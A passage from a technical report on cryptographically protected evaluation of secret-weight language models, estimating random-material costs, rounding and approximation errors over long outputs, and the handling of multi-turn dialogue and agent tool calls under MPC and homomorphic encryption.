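For 128 tokens, the formula gives 255.4 GB, which matches Gupta and colleagues' measurement for Llama-2-7B, a model of the same shape. The fixed 48.2 GB is almost exactly 8 bytes for each of the 6.5 billion weights in the model's layers (counting a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes), so it probably consists of the masks for the weights. The 1.44 GB per token covers operations such as the activation functions and the rescaling of products, and the last term covers attention.

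With a KV cache, a decoding step would need 1.44 GB of random material for the new token and about 0.002 GB for each earlier token. The figure for earlier tokens could be from 0.0014 to 0.0028 GB, because SIGMA skips some of the work for masked-out positions. The step would need another 48.2 GB if the parties masked the weights again at every step. The table applies these figures to answers that follow a 128-token prompt, without counting the prompt itself. The last column assumes a model of the same shape that can handle such a long context.

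| Method | One answer of 1,000 tokens | 100 such answers | One run of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cache | 1,600 TB | 160,000 TB | 470 million TB |
| Cache, new masks for the weights at each step | 51 TB | 5,100 TB | 15,000 TB |
| Cache, weights masked once | 2.7 TB | 270 TB | 10,200 TB |

The single long run has the same number of tokens as the 100 separate answers, but it needs 38 times as much random material when the system uses a cache and masks the weights once. Almost all of this material is for attention, because each token in the long run attends to about 50,000 earlier tokens on average.

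Over Gupta and colleagues' 9.4 Gbps link, sending one party's material for the 1,000-token answer would take 38 minutes. Sending the material for the 100 answers would take 2.7 days, and for the long run about 100 days. A dealer as fast as theirs would make the material for the long run in only about nine days.

### Answers of unknown length

The parties don't know in advance when the model will stop, so if they prepare all the random material before the test, they must prepare enough for every answer to be as long as they allow. In the earlier test, with 70 answers of 100 tokens, 25 of 300 and five of 1,000, the answers would use 41 TB, but the parties would have to prepare 270 TB. If they pad every answer to 1,000 tokens to hide its length, they use all 270 TB.

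The parties can't simply save unused material for another question. If they mask each cached key and value only once, the material for token 101 contains products with the masks of tokens 1 to 100. To use it in another answer, they would have to put the same masks on different keys and values, which would reveal the differences between the two answers' keys and values. They could avoid this by masking the whole cache afresh at each step. But Llama-2-7B caches 262,144 numbers per token, so each step would need another 2 MB for every earlier token, roughly doubling the attention material.

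Alternatively, the dealer can make the material during the test and stay a few tokens ahead of the model. Peng and colleagues say the parties need a sustained stream of keys rather than a single batch at the start. Gupta and colleagues' dealer could keep up, since it made the keys for a pass in 20 seconds and the parties took 23 seconds to use them. However, the link to each party would have to carry about 88 Gbps, which would be especially hard between countries. The dealer would also have to stay online throughout the test and would learn the length of every answer.

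### Storage and interrupted runs

A few terabytes fit on ordinary server drives, but 10,200 TB would require a large storage facility for each party. The material also needs protection, because anyone who recorded the masked values during a test and later obtained both parties' shares of the masks could recover the secrets. Each party should therefore erase its material as soon as it has used it.

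If the parties restore a backup after a crash and rerun the last steps with the same material, they reveal nothing new as long as every input and random choice is the same. If even one number is different, they mask two different secrets with the same random number. A dishonest party could cause this by faking a crash and changing its input.

Xue and colleagues' design prevents this with a ledger that labels all random material by session and purpose and allows each piece to be used only once. After any failure, the system discards the rest of the current batch, including unused material. Small batches limit the loss. The parties can keep their shares of the KV cache and continue from the last complete token if they remask the cache and use new random material.

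### Who could be the dealer?

The dealer never receives the questions or the weights, but it knows every mask. If it colluded with the developer, they could read the test. If it colluded with the evaluator, they could remove the masks from the weights and obtain the whole model.

This makes it hard for rival companies or governments to agree on a dealer. Another AI developer would have an obvious reason to want the weights. A cloud company may have invested in the developer or sell a competing model. A government testing institute might be acceptable for tests within one country if it isn't also the evaluator, but a developer in another country may not trust it.

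PUMA needs no dealer, but the operator of its third server is in much the same position. Dong and colleagues suggest having different cloud companies host the servers. One advantage of a dealer is that its work can end before the test begins. The developer and evaluator could inspect a machine together, let it produce all the material in a sealed room, and then wipe the machine. But this requires storing enough material for the longest possible answers, so it suits short tests much better than long agent runs.

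A dealer could also sabotage a test by supplying faulty material. In the earlier multiplication, a value of 41 instead of 40 for c would change the result from 30 to 31. The parties can check for this by opening a random sample of triples and then discarding them. If 1,000 of a million triples are faulty, opening 10,000 will almost certainly expose the fraud. A sample of that size would probably miss a single faulty triple, so a high-stakes test would need a protocol that also checks the results. Xue and colleagues estimate that such protection increases the offline material for BERT-base from 17.1 GB to 37.6 GB when an external dealer supplies it.

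### Reducing the offline work

On BERT and GPT-style models, the keys in Ma and colleagues' FuseFSS were 20% to 24% smaller than SIGMA's and took 14% to 23% less time to make. For LLaMA-7B with 64 tokens, they were only 8% smaller. Newer GPUs also speed up key generation. On the ones Ma and colleagues used, SIGMA's dealer made 146 GB of keys in 6.4 seconds, almost twice the speed Gupta and colleagues had measured. But sending the keys already took much longer than making them, so a faster dealer saves little time unless the network also improves.

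Another option is to use public weights where possible, since multiplying a secret-shared number by a weight that both parties know needs no triple. Rathee and colleagues suggest this for models that a developer built by fine-tuning an open one. In one version, the developer changes only the final layers, so the evaluator can run the public layers on its own computer and the parties use MPC only for the rest. Fine-tuning half of the layers roughly halved the time and traffic, and the models kept 93% to 100% of the performance of full fine-tuning. This doesn't help with a model whose weights are all secret.

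Removing the dealer from FSS is much harder than removing it from triples. The two parties have to compute the correction at every level of the tree without seeing each other's seeds. Peng and colleagues reproduced the best existing protocol and found that generating a 16-bit key took about 80 kB of traffic per party, almost 300 times the size of the key. Generating one such key for each GeLU in a 128-token pass of GPT-2 small would take about 380 GB per party. The parties also have to expand the whole tree, because neither knows the path to the hidden position, and the number of entries grows from 65,536 in a 16-bit tree to more than four billion in a 32-bit tree.

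KORD, Peng and colleagues' own system, replaces the dealer with a pair of special chips, one at each party's site. The chips exchange encrypted messages once per key, reconstruct the hidden position internally, and give each party its half of the key. In a test with an image-recognition model, this cut key generation from over 96% of the total time to 11.9%. Peng and colleagues project a speed of 12.75 million 32-bit keys per second. At that rate, generating a key for every activation function in a 128-token pass of Llama-2-7B would take 3.5 seconds.

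Each party must trust the chip in the other's building, because anyone who opens either chip and reads its secrets can recover both parties' masks. In an evaluation, the developer would have unlimited physical access to one chip and a strong interest in what the test contains. KORD also assumes semi-honest parties.

VIGOR-DFA, a chip design by Xue and colleagues, protects against a party that tampers with the computation. A protected module next to each GPU's cache acts as a local dealer. It makes keys when the GPU needs them and uses them immediately, so nobody has to send or store them. For one BERT-base query, their performance model predicts less than 1 MB of offline traffic instead of 37.6 GB, and a total time of 3.83 seconds instead of 43.9.

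However, the module has both the masks and the masked values, so it can work out the secrets. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that FSS therefore adds no formal confidentiality in this arrangement. In their model, computing the functions directly inside the module was just as fast, at 3.82 seconds. A developer and evaluator who trust such a module rely on the security of a chip, much as they would with Trask and colleagues' hardware enclave.

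## How approximation errors build up over long outputs

Secure computation rarely produces exactly the numbers that the ordinary model would. The errors have four sources:

- Polynomials or lookup tables replace softmax, GeLU and normalisation.
- MPC systems round fractions, and very occasionally the rounding step fails and produces a huge error.
- CKKS adds noise to every ciphertext, especially during bootstraps.
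- An encrypted one-hot vector is only close to 0 and 1, so a blend of several tokens goes back into the model.

These errors may be harmless in a single pass, but a long answer gives them thousands of chances to do damage.

### From a small error to a different token

Under greedy decoding, an error matters immediately only if it changes which logit is largest. If "Paris" has a logit of 2 and "the" a logit of 1, errors of 0.1 do not change the chosen token. If the logits are 2.00 and 1.95, the same errors can change it.

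If the system picks the right token and looks up its exact embedding, the next step starts from a correct input. But the KV cache still carries old errors forward, because each layer stores a slightly wrong key and value that every later token attends to. Attention's weighted average partly cancels random errors, but not errors in the same direction.

Once a token changes, the secure and ordinary models continue from different texts. If each step has an independent chance p of changing the token, the chance of generating n tokens without a change is (1 − p)ⁿ.

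| Chance of a change per token | 100 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 13.5% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 81.9% | 36.8% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 98.0% | 90.5% |

A changed token doesn't necessarily change the score. Near-ties often occur where several words fit equally well, and writing "large" instead of "big" does no harm. But in a computer command or a line of code, one wrong token can ruin the answer.

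### Rounding failures under MPC

Multiplying two fractions doubles the length of the fractional part, so under MPC the parties have to scale each product back down (Harth-Kitzerow, Suresh and Carle, *SoK*, 2025). Cryptographers call this step truncation.

Suppose numbers wrap around at 1,000,000 and the parties keep two decimal places. They store 1.21 as 121 and 0.50 as 50. The product is 6,050, which represents 0.6050, so they need to divide it by 100 to return to two decimal places. In a common two-party method, each party divides its own share without sending a message. The second party first subtracts 1,000,000 from its share, which doesn't change the sum because numbers wrap around.

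| Shares of 6,050 | After division | Total | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408,120 and 597,930 | 4,081 and −4,020 | 61 | 0.61 |
| 2,000 and 4,050 | 20 and −9,959 | −9,939 | −99.39 |

The correct product is 0.605. The result in the first row is off by less than one unit in the last digit, and *SecONNds* (2025) cites earlier work showing that neural networks tolerate such errors well. In the second row, the shares add up to 6,050 without wrapping, so subtracting 1,000,000 makes the result far too small. This happens whenever the first share is 6,050 or less, which is about 0.6% of the time.

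In general, the chance of failure is the size of the stored number divided by the number at which values wrap. *CrypTen* (2021) gives this formula for any number of parties. For the two-party method, Pentyala and colleagues give an upper limit of twice the largest number the parties might store, divided by the number at which values wrap.

Real systems usually wrap at 2⁶⁴, which makes failures rare, but a language model truncates often. In GPT-2 small, the matrix products inside the layers produce about 92,000 results per token, or 184 million over 2,000 tokens, excluding attention scores. With 16 binary digits after the point, a product of about 1 is stored as 2³² before truncation, so one truncation in 2³² fails. The chance of at least one failure in the answer is then about 4%. With 12 binary digits, it is about 0.02%. Each extra binary digit halves the rounding error but makes failures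 four times as likely.

With 16 digits, a failure turns a value of about 1 into roughly minus four billion. The next LayerNorm squares that number, which overflows the number format and makes the rest of the token's computation meaningless. No party notices, because each sees only random-looking shares. The damaged keys and values stay in the cache for the rest of the answer.

*High Performance Logistic Regression for Privacy-Preserving Genome Analysis* (2020) describes truncation failures as "a real issue" in a computation with over seven billion secure multiplications. The remedy was to keep only 10 to 12 fractional binary digits and to truncate only when necessary. With 12 digits, accuracy was indistinguishable from the unencrypted version's. A language model may need more digits. With 8,000 tokens in the context, the average attention weight is 0.000125, but the smallest positive fraction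 that 12 binary digits can represent is about 0.00024, so the parties would round many weights down to zero.

Other systems change the truncation step itself:

- SecONNds computes a secret bit that shows whether the shares wrapped, then uses it to correct the result. This prevents the large errors but takes 127 secure AND operations for a 64-bit number, or one if the parties already know the number's sign.
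- *TruncFormer* (2024) works out the largest possible size of every intermediate result in advance and truncates only where the next result could overflow.
- Many systems leave a wide margin of unused leading digits, as *Privacy-Preserving Inference for Quantized BERT Models* (2025) notes. The parties then have to process and send longer numbers.

For long answers, an exact method or a much wider margin seems worth the extra work. Going from 64-bit to 128-bit numbers would make failures negligible but would at least double the traffic.

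### How precise do the nonlinear functions need to be?

Approximated functions introduce a small error at every step. Yu and colleagues measured the precision of the approximations in bits, where each extra bit halves the typical error, so 10 bits means an error of about 1/1,024. They also replaced the nonlinear functions with their approximations in an unencrypted simulation and measured the effect on perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

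| Test | PEGASUS | Cachemir | ROSETTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, scores from −32 to 32, 512 tokens | 5.9 bits | 9.7 bits | 11.2 bits |
| Softmax, same range, 8,000 tokens | 8.2 bits | 10.4 bits | 15.1 bits |
| Normalisation, 4,096 numbers, widest range | 4.7 bits | 9.1 bits | 15.8 bits |
| Increase in Llama-3-8B's perplexity | 30.0% | 1.4% | 1.6% |

The perplexities are averages over five datasets. ROSETTA's functions are more precise than Cachemir's, but the perplexities are almost the same, so Llama-3-8B seems to gain little from more than nine or ten bits of precision. PEGASUS, the older hybrid of CKKS and TFHE, has five to eight bits, which is clearly too few.

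Models differ widely in how well they tolerate errors, so a developer can't assume that approximations that work for one model will work for another. PEGASUS's approximations raised perplexity by 10% for Mistral-7B and by 266% for Qwen2-7B. On a DeepSeek model based on Llama, ROSETTA raised perplexity by 3.3% and Cachemir by only 0.3%.

An approximation can also fail completely if its inputs leave the range it was designed for. In 31 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, the attention scores spanned less than 64, but in the last layer they spanned up to 109. NEXUS and MOAI use a maximum score fixed in advance. That maximum didn't cover these ranges, and the perplexity diverged. The widest range in Yu and colleagues' normalisation benchmark covered only about 72% of the model's normalisation operations.

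Longer contexts can cause similar problems. Yu and colleagues rebuilt an earlier softmax method by Cho and colleagues, which was designed for a wide range of scores, and tested it on scores from −128 to 128. Its precision fell from 17 bits with 512 tokens to 9 with 2,000 and 4 with 8,000. ROSETTA's precision rose from 12 bits to 18. Four bits of precision means a typical error of 1/16 in each attention weight, when the average weight is only 1/8,000. With errors that large, the 8,000 weights can't all be positive and add up to 1. Cho and colleagues might have tuned their method better, but a system that works with short prompts still needs separate tests with long ones.

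### AR-HE's wrong token

Yu and colleagues don't explain the decline, but Kanpak and Unat traced a failure in a related softmax method to a single division. They ran nanoGPT with random weights, both with AR-HE and without encryption, and compared the outputs. They used one prompt of each length from 40 to 52 tokens and generated two tokens from each. All the tokens matched except at length 48, where the first one was wrong.

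To find the cause, they decrypted every intermediate result of a failed step, which a real server could not do. They used an earlier set of encryption parameters, under which the failure occurred at length 49. The error came from the first division in the attention softmax. The divisor was within 6% of its value in a normal step, but the result of the division differed from the normal one by a factor of 56.

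The bootstrap before the division caused the failure. It added an error of about −0.0056 in the failed step, compared with −0.00017 in the normal one. These errors matter most when the divisor is small. For example, if the correct divisor is 0.006, its reciprocal is about 167. With the smaller error, the server computes 1/0.00583, or about 172, which is 3% too high. With the larger error, it computes 1/0.0004, or 2,500, which is about 15 times the correct value.

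The divisor in the model's first layer shrinks as the context grows, and with Kanpak and Unat's parameters it reached the size of the larger error at about 45 tokens. Multiplying all divisors by a constant would protect the small ones, but it would push larger ones in the next layer above 2, where the division method stops working. They calculate that a single constant can work only if the largest divisor is at most 12.6 times the smallest, and the ratio exceeds this limit at about 51 tokens. They list the problem as unsolved.

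Tokens can still be correct past this point, because the size of the error varies from one bootstrap to the next. In longer runs, AR-HE matched the unencrypted model on all 24 tokens for one prompt (reaching a context of 55), all 16 for another, and only 5 of 8 for a third. The first prompt was among the best of twenty screened, so its result is probably better than average.

These tests are too short to show that errors are rare. Even 24 matches in a row are compatible with an error rate above 10% per token. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator would need about 3,000 tokens without a mismatch. AR-HE would take 19 days to generate that many tokens with GPT-2 small.

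Running the same prompt again would not expose an error, because AR-HE returned the same 16 tokens even with a new encryption key. Checking that the model's final hidden state is close to the correct one is also not enough, because an almost perfect hidden state can still give the wrong token if two logits are nearly tied. Kanpak and Unat measured this closeness on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and found that one step gave the right token at 0.754 while another gave the wrong token at 0.9997.

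Noise from adding tokens to the cache was a much smaller problem. Each time the server appends a key or value to a shared ciphertext, it adds a little noise to the entries already there. At the growth rate Kanpak and Unat measured, 100 times as many additions would make the total error about 42 times as large. Independent errors would cancel more, making the total only 10 times as large. Even so, after 64 additions the error was about one ten-thousandth of the permitted limit, and a ciphertext for GPT-2 small has room for only 16 positions.

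### Blended tokens

An imperfect one-hot vector adds an error to the next input even when the model's own computation was correct. In the earlier sampling example, the running totals were 0.237 for "the", 0.881 for "Paris", 0.968 for "a" and 1 for "Lyon". The server compares these totals with the random number r using a step function, which should return 0 for totals below r and 1 for totals above it. If r is almost exactly 0.237, an approximate step function returns about 0.5 for "the", and the vector becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) instead of having a single 1. With the embeddings (1, 0) for "the" and (3, 2) for "Paris", the model then receives (2, 1), which isn't the embedding of any token.

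The evaluator can't see this in the finished text, because it decrypts the vector, takes the largest entry and reads an ordinary word. But the model continued from the blend, which also affects the keys and values in the cache, so every later token can attend to it.

Rho, Seo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* that no polynomial can eliminate this error. The correct vector jumps as r crosses the boundary between two tokens, for example from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 0). A polynomial is continuous, so it has to pass through values in between in a zone around the boundary, and r, being random, has a positive chance of landing there. A higher-degree polynomial narrows this zone, and the error outside it shrinks exponentially with the degree. But neither the zone's width nor the error outside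 it reaches zero, so the average error is always positive.

The proof applies to CKKS, which can compute only polynomials. MPC protocols with exact comparisons can produce shares of true zeros and ones, as can schemes that work on whole numbers. With CKKS, the evaluator can also avoid blends by staying online and choosing each token itself. Choosing tokens greedily under CKKS doesn't prevent blends, because the correct vector still jumps when one logit overtakes another.

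Large vocabularies make blends worse. Suppose ten tokens with almost no probability come between "the" and "Paris" in the vocabulary. The running total is about 0.237 at each of the ten, so each gets a weight of 0.25, while "the" and "Paris" get 0.5 each. The weights add up to 3.5 instead of 1. In one of Rho and colleagues' examples, the weights added up to 3.96 and the largest weight was only 0.46.

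Rho and colleagues propose two remedies. Post-processing replaces each weight x with 3x² − 2x³, which moves 0.93 up to 0.99 and 0.04 down to 0.005. It leaves a weight of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't separate an even blend. Reordering puts similar tokens next to each other in the vocabulary, so that a blend is more likely to combine "connection" with "connect" than with an unrelated word. It doesn't change the model's probabilities. Finding the best order is a version of the travelling salesman problem, that of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Rho and colleagues use a simple approximation that always moves to the nearest unused token.

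They tested both remedies with Llama-2-7B in an unencrypted simulation of the sampling step. Each answer was 1,500 tokens long, and they counted how many got stuck repeating the token "MS". The figures are averages over three runs of 100 answers.

| Prompt | No remedy | Post-processing | Reordering | Both | Exact sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce yourself | 19.0% | 12.0% | 10.3% | 8.3% | 0% |
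| Describe overcoming a challenge | 19.0% | 7.7% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Describe the US school maths curriculum | 23.0% | 8.3% | 13.3% | 5.7% | 0% |

A collapse rate of 19% corresponds to only about one collapse per 7,000 tokens. If the rate stayed constant, 75% of answers would collapse within 10,000 tokens, and 44% would still collapse with both remedies.

Other answers became less coherent without collapsing. GPT-4 rated the answers to the first prompt on a scale from 0 (mostly coherent) to 4 (mostly incoherent). The average rating was 1.54 with no remedy, 0.90 with both remedies and 0.64 with exact sampling.

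Fine-tuning the model on a narrow subject, combined with the other remedies, reduced collapses to between 0% and 2% for all three prompts, because fine-tuning left fewer plausible tokens at each step. An evaluator can't fine-tune the model, since it would then be testing a different one.

Rho and colleagues expect similar results under real encryption, but their simulation covers only the sampling step. A full encrypted run would add errors from bootstraps and from the approximated functions in every layer.

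### Why perplexity doesn't test generation

In a perplexity test, the model reads an existing text and predicts each next token. If it predicts token 100 badly, it still reads the correct token 100 before predicting token 101. When it generates freely, it has to continue from its own mistake. The test also skips token selection and the embedding lookup, so it can't detect blended tokens. Kanpak and Unat make the same point about Yu and Li's accuracy tests of Cachemir, in which a supplied text fills the cache.

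An average can also hide rare failures. Suppose a system is perfect except at one position in 1,000, where it gives the correct token a probability of one in a million instead of one in ten. Perplexity rises by only 1.2%, which is less than the 1.6% increase for ROSETTA. In free generation, about 86% of 2,000-token answers would contain at least one such failure. ROSETTA's errors may be spread evenly and do much less harm, but we can't tell from perplexity alone.

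Measuring the perplexity of the generated text doesn't help much either. One of Rho and colleagues' collapsed answers was mostly "MS", yet its perplexity was just 12.7 because repetition is easy to predict.

### Ordinary models also vary

Rounding can change tokens even without encryption. Language models usually run with 16-bit numbers, and computers round after every addition. One common 16-bit format, bfloat16, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 rounds back to 256, so doing it twice still gives 256, while adding the two ones together first gives 258. A GPU may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is processing, so the same prompt can produce different answers even when the model always picks the most likely token.

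Rounding in this format can change a number by up to 0.4%, so many of the approximations in secure systems are no coarser than ordinary arithmetic. But errors in CKKS and fixed-point arithmetic don't shrink along with the numbers they affect, as ordinary rounding errors do, which is why AR-HE's small divisor was so vulnerable. Ordinary systems also look up exactly one embedding and have nothing comparable to a truncation failure.

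Requiring a secure system to reproduce every token would therefore be unfair. The developer can run the ordinary model on different hardware or with different batch sizes and count how often the answers diverge. If the secure version diverges at a similar rate, its small errors are probably no worse than the ones customers already experience.

### Testing whether scores are preserved

For one-token answers, such as those to multiple-choice questions, comparing next-token probabilities is enough to limit how much the score can change. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the secure and ordinary models give to any set of tokens. If d is 0.1%, the expected score can't change by more than 0.1 percentage points. For an answer of n tokens, the limit is 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ, which is 86 percentage points for 2,000 tokens. The actual change is likely to be far smaller, but the parties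 have to compare scores directly to measure it.

They can run the same public questions through both versions with the same settings and random seed, then count the questions on which the results differ. Suppose that out of 400 questions, only the ordinary version answers 12 correctly and only the secure version answers another 8 correctly. The secure version's score is then 1 percentage point lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.2 points lower to 1.2 points higher.

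Before the comparison, the parties should agree on the largest loss they would accept. If it is 3 points, this result isn't good enough, even though the difference isn't statistically significant. With 800 questions and the same proportions, the interval would run from 2.5 points lower to 0.5 points higher, and the secure version would pass.

Using the same questions for both versions makes the comparison more precise. With separate sets of 400 questions and a score of about 50%, the uncertainty would be roughly three times as large. A shared seed helps less with long answers, because the two versions continue from different texts after the first changed token. The parties may then need several answers per question to compare success rates.

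As in the tests for dropped tokens, the public questions should resemble the secret ones, especially in length. A system that passes with 100-token answers could still fail at 1,500 tokens or when the context grows.

Running hundreds of long answers under encryption may take too long. The developer could instead simulate most of them without encryption and check the simulation against a smaller number of encrypted runs. The simulation should include bootstrap noise measured during real runs. When Kanpak and Unat tested bootstraps in isolation, the error was about 0.000002, thousands of times smaller than the error that caused AR-HE's wrong token.

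Evaluators should also count collapsed answers separately instead of marking them as failures of the model. If 8.3% of answers collapse before the model finishes the task, a model that would otherwise succeed 50% of the time scores about 46%.

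## Dialogue and tool calls

Many tests need more than one question and answer. Someone probing a model's safeguards adapts each question to the previous answer. An agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools, has to read the result of each action before choosing the next. In both cases, new text arrives mid-conversation, and the model has to process it along with all the earlier text.

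### A dialogue in three turns

Suppose the evaluator's first question has 60 tokens, its two follow-ups have 30 each, and the model gives three answers of 100 tokens.

1. The evaluator encrypts or secret-shares the first question. The prefill also produces the first token of the answer, and the parties generate the other 99 in decoding steps.
2. The evaluator decrypts the answer, reads it and writes a follow-up. The parties run a second prefill over 31 tokens: the 30 new ones and the last token of the answer, which the model chose but has not yet read. Each of these attends to the whole cache and to the new tokens before it. Their keys and values join the cache, and the model writes its second answer.
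3. The parties do the same for the last question.

If the cache doesn't survive between turns, each prefill has to cover the whole conversation so far.

| Turn | Prefill tokens, cache kept | Prefill tokens, cache lost | Decoding steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 99 |
| 2 | 31 | 190 | 99 |
| 3 | 31 | 320 | 99 |
| Total | 122 | 570 | 297 |

Cachemir, by Yu and Li, takes about as long to process a prompt token as to generate a new one, roughly 85 seconds with Llama-3-8B. At that speed, the dialogue would take 9.9 hours with the cache and 20.5 hours without it. The cache would save less time in a system that processes a prompt's tokens together.

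These are estimates because nobody seems to have timed a second prefill on a protected cache. In the published tests of AR-HE, Cachemir and CryptoGen, one prompt fills the cache, and the model then generates tokens one by one. CryptoGen, by Zhang and colleagues, stores prompt tokens and generated tokens in different layouts, so a follow-up question would need either a new block in the prompt layout or a slow token-by-token prefill. In AR-HE, Kanpak and Unat reserve ciphertexts for the longest possible context before the first step, so the parties would have to agree in advance on a maximum length for the whole dialogue.

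A saved cache also lets the evaluator try several follow-ups from the same point. Testing ten different second questions takes ten prefills of 31 tokens each instead of 190 each. Under MPC, the parties can copy their shares of the cache, but each branch needs fresh random material for its new tokens.

### Keeping the cache between turns

Under HE, the developer must keep the encrypted cache and the keys for rotations and bootstraps. The evaluator must keep its secret key, because nobody can use the cache without it. In two-party MPC, each side must keep its own shares, and losing either set destroys the cache. PUMA's three servers could recover from losing one server's shares, since any two servers hold all the pieces.

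At Cachemir's 17 GB per 1,024 tokens, the 420-token dialogue takes up about 7 GB. While the evaluator reads a reply and writes the next message, the developer can move this data to ordinary storage and use the GPU for another question.

Ordinary services often delete caches during such pauses. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The cache held 95.7% of input tokens, and most of the misses came while a user was reading or typing. These misses still added 3.8 times as many tokens to prefill as new input did. Recomputing a lost cache takes much longer under secure computation. Losing it before the third question above would add 289 tokens of prefill, or almost seven hours at Cachemir's speed.

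The parties should also avoid permanently dropping tokens to save space. *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) calls this unsuitable for dialogue because a later turn may need the dropped tokens. It describes RocketKV-MT, which keeps all tokens but selects only some to use in each turn.

### Recognising a tool call

A model calls a tool by writing the tool's name and arguments in an agreed format, followed by a marker that ends the call. In the loop Hydari and Iqbal describe, a program parses the text into an action, a tool or other outside system returns an observation, and the program adds the observation to the agent's state. Under secure computation, a new prefill adds the observation to the cache, as it would a follow-up question.

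If the evaluator decrypts every token as it appears, it can spot the marker that ends a tool call and tell the developer to stop. If the evaluator stays offline, as in AR-HE, the server can't read the marker and generates a preset number of tokens. The model may then continue past the call and invent the tool's output. The evaluator has to discard this extra text, and the server has to remove or mask the text's keys and values. Removing them openly reveals the length of the call. Under MPC, the parties can instead open a single "call finished" bit at agreed lengths, as they can for the end of an answer.

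### Where the tool runs

| | Evaluator's sandbox | Developer's servers | Inside the secure computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer learns | Number, lengths and timing of calls | The same, plus arguments and output | At most the number, lengths and timing of calls |
| Work beyond running the tool | Prefill of the output | Prefill of the output | Prefill, hidden parsing and unused tools |
| Feasible tools | Almost any software | Almost any software, including the developer's own | Arithmetic, table lookups and small searches |
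| Evaluator stays online | Yes | Yes, if only it can decrypt | No |

A sandbox is an isolated computer where an agent's commands can't harm anything outside it. The evaluator learns nothing new about the weights by running tools there, because it is already entitled to read the model's output. A sandbox can also handle most of what coding agents do. In the sessions Zhu and colleagues recorded, three tools, used mainly to run commands and read or edit files, made up more than 80% of each agent's calls.

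The developer may still want to block certain calls, such as an attack on a real website. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) proposes a way to check calls without reading them. A controller on the user's side turns the proposed call and its context into a compact list of numbers, encrypts the list and sends it to an auditing service. The service computes a result under HE, which the controller decrypts and uses to decide whether to allow the call. The controller must be trustworthy, because an evaluator that runs its own could ignore the result.

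Running a tool on the developer's servers makes sense if the tool is itself secret, such as the developer's own search index. But the tool call's arguments often repeat parts of the question, so the developer may learn what the test is about. With CKKS, returning decrypted text to the server also risks key recovery.

Letting the developer read a tool's output doesn't speed up the prefill much. The output's tokens attend to the secret question, so from the second layer on, their keys and values depend on secret data, and only those in the first layer can stay unencrypted. Park and colleagues' shortcut for public text works because their public text comes before the secret part.

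### Tools inside the secure computation

To run even a calculator, the parties have to convert secret tokens into numbers, do the arithmetic and convert the result back into tokens. They also have to hide which tool the model called, and whether it called one at all. If the model could call any of five tools after each of 200 tokens, the parties would run all five each time, for a total of 1,000 runs, and use secret bits to select the right result. Allowing calls only after every 50th token would reduce the total to 20 runs.

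General software is too slow to run under secure computation. An ordinary processor executes roughly a billion instructions per second. If each instruction took one round of communication on a local network with a round-trip time of 0.1 milliseconds, one second of ordinary computing would take about 28 hours. Hiding which instruction runs and which part of memory it uses would take far longer.

Searching a small collection of documents is feasible. *GoldenRetriever* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) encrypts a query as a list of 384 numbers under CKKS. The server compares the encrypted query with every document and computes a mask that is close to 1 for documents above a similarity threshold and close to 0 for the others. It then multiplies the documents' token numbers by the mask and returns the whole collection, with the unselected documents reduced to zeros.

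The mask has to be extremely precise. If it is 0.98 instead of 1, token number 60,000 becomes 58,800, a different token. Gao and colleagues therefore apply the polynomial 35x⁴ − 84x⁵ + 70x⁶ − 20x⁷, which turns 0.98 into 0.9999947. The token number then comes out as 59,999.7, which rounds to 60,000. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, and the same mask error would shift its highest token numbers by up to 0.68, so they would round to the wrong token. A vocabulary this large needs a more precise mask or a higher-degree polynomial.

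| Method | Documents | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|
| No encryption | 100 | 3.7 |
| Threshold | 100 | 1,052 |
| Threshold | 500 | 2,113 |
| Threshold | 1,000 | 4,361 |
| Encrypted ranking | 100 | 16,580 |

In these tests, which ran on CPUs, each additional document took about 3.7 seconds on average, so searching a million documents would take around six weeks. In GoldenRetriever, the server that runs the language model holds the secret key and decrypts the selected documents. In an evaluation, the developer could read those documents if it owned that server, so the evaluator should hold the key instead and supply the documents to the model through a secure prefill.

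If the evaluator runs the search itself, it can use private information retrieval, which fetches entries from a database without revealing which ones. *PILLAR* (2026) does this for public collections held by an outside server, so an evaluator could use it to hide an agent's searches from the search provider. It first finds candidates by matching words, then fetches numerical summaries of only those candidates and ranks them on the user's computer. One version needs a single round of communication. *PRAG* (2026) handles secret collections. The owner uploads the collection encrypted under CKKS, and the server builds a search index without decrypting it.

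*AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) protects data that agents exchange. A program outside the language model encrypts each result so that only people allowed to see all the data used to produce it can read it. For instance, a manager might ask for one employee's salary if a colleague earns over $100,000, and for a different employee's salary if not. The answer would reveal something about the colleague's salary, so the manager needs permission to see that too. The agents reasoned correctly in at least 84% of 914 scenarios, and the data stayed private in all of them. *AgentCrypt* can use HE to compute on stored data, but the language model runs unencrypted, so its operator could read a test question. There seem to be no published timings for a complete agent whose model runs under MPC or HE.

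### An episode with 50 calls

Suppose an agent makes 50 calls, writing 200 tokens before each and receiving 1,000 tokens from each tool. These proportions are realistic because at the median step in Zhu and colleagues' data, the service added 875 tokens to the context and the model wrote 214. The table lists prefill and decoding separately and leaves out the opening prompt. Its figures depend on the cache surviving.

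| Quantity | Prefill of tool output | Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Attention scores per head and layer | 1.51 billion | 0.30 billion |
| Time at Cachemir's speed | 49 days | 10 days |
| Time at PermLLM's speed | 2.3 hours | 8.2 hours |
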